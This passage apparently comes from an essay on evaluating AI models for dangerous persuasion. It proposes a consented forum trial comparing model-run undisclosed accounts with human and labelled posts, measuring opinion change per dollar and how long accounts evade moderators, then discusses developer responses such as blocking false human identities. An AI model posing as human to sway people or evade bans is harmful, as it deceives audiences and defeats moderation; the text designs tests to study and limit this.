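
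A test of covert influence would need to study a group of accounts and its audience, because most people who see a fake account's posts read them without asking it anything. Researchers could set up a private forum, recruit members who consent to undisclosed accounts, and run it for several weeks. They would compare posts by the model with posts by human campaigners, posts that carry an AI label, and no campaign. They would measure the change in opinion per dollar and how long the accounts last before moderators or members report them. The second measure is needed because labels made little difference to the persuasiveness of single messages in earlier experiments, so passing for human may matter mostly because it keeps an account from being banned.

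A developer would have to choose its response before either trial began. For example, if a model raised the money obtained per dollar spent by some stated multiple, the developer could stop ordinary users from giving the model a false human identity, share warning signs with banks, and delay wider access until these measures worked in a repeat of the trial. The choice is harder for political persuasion. Karnofsky points out that a ban might mainly help people who are willing to break it, and that it could sometimes be better to let everyone use the model.
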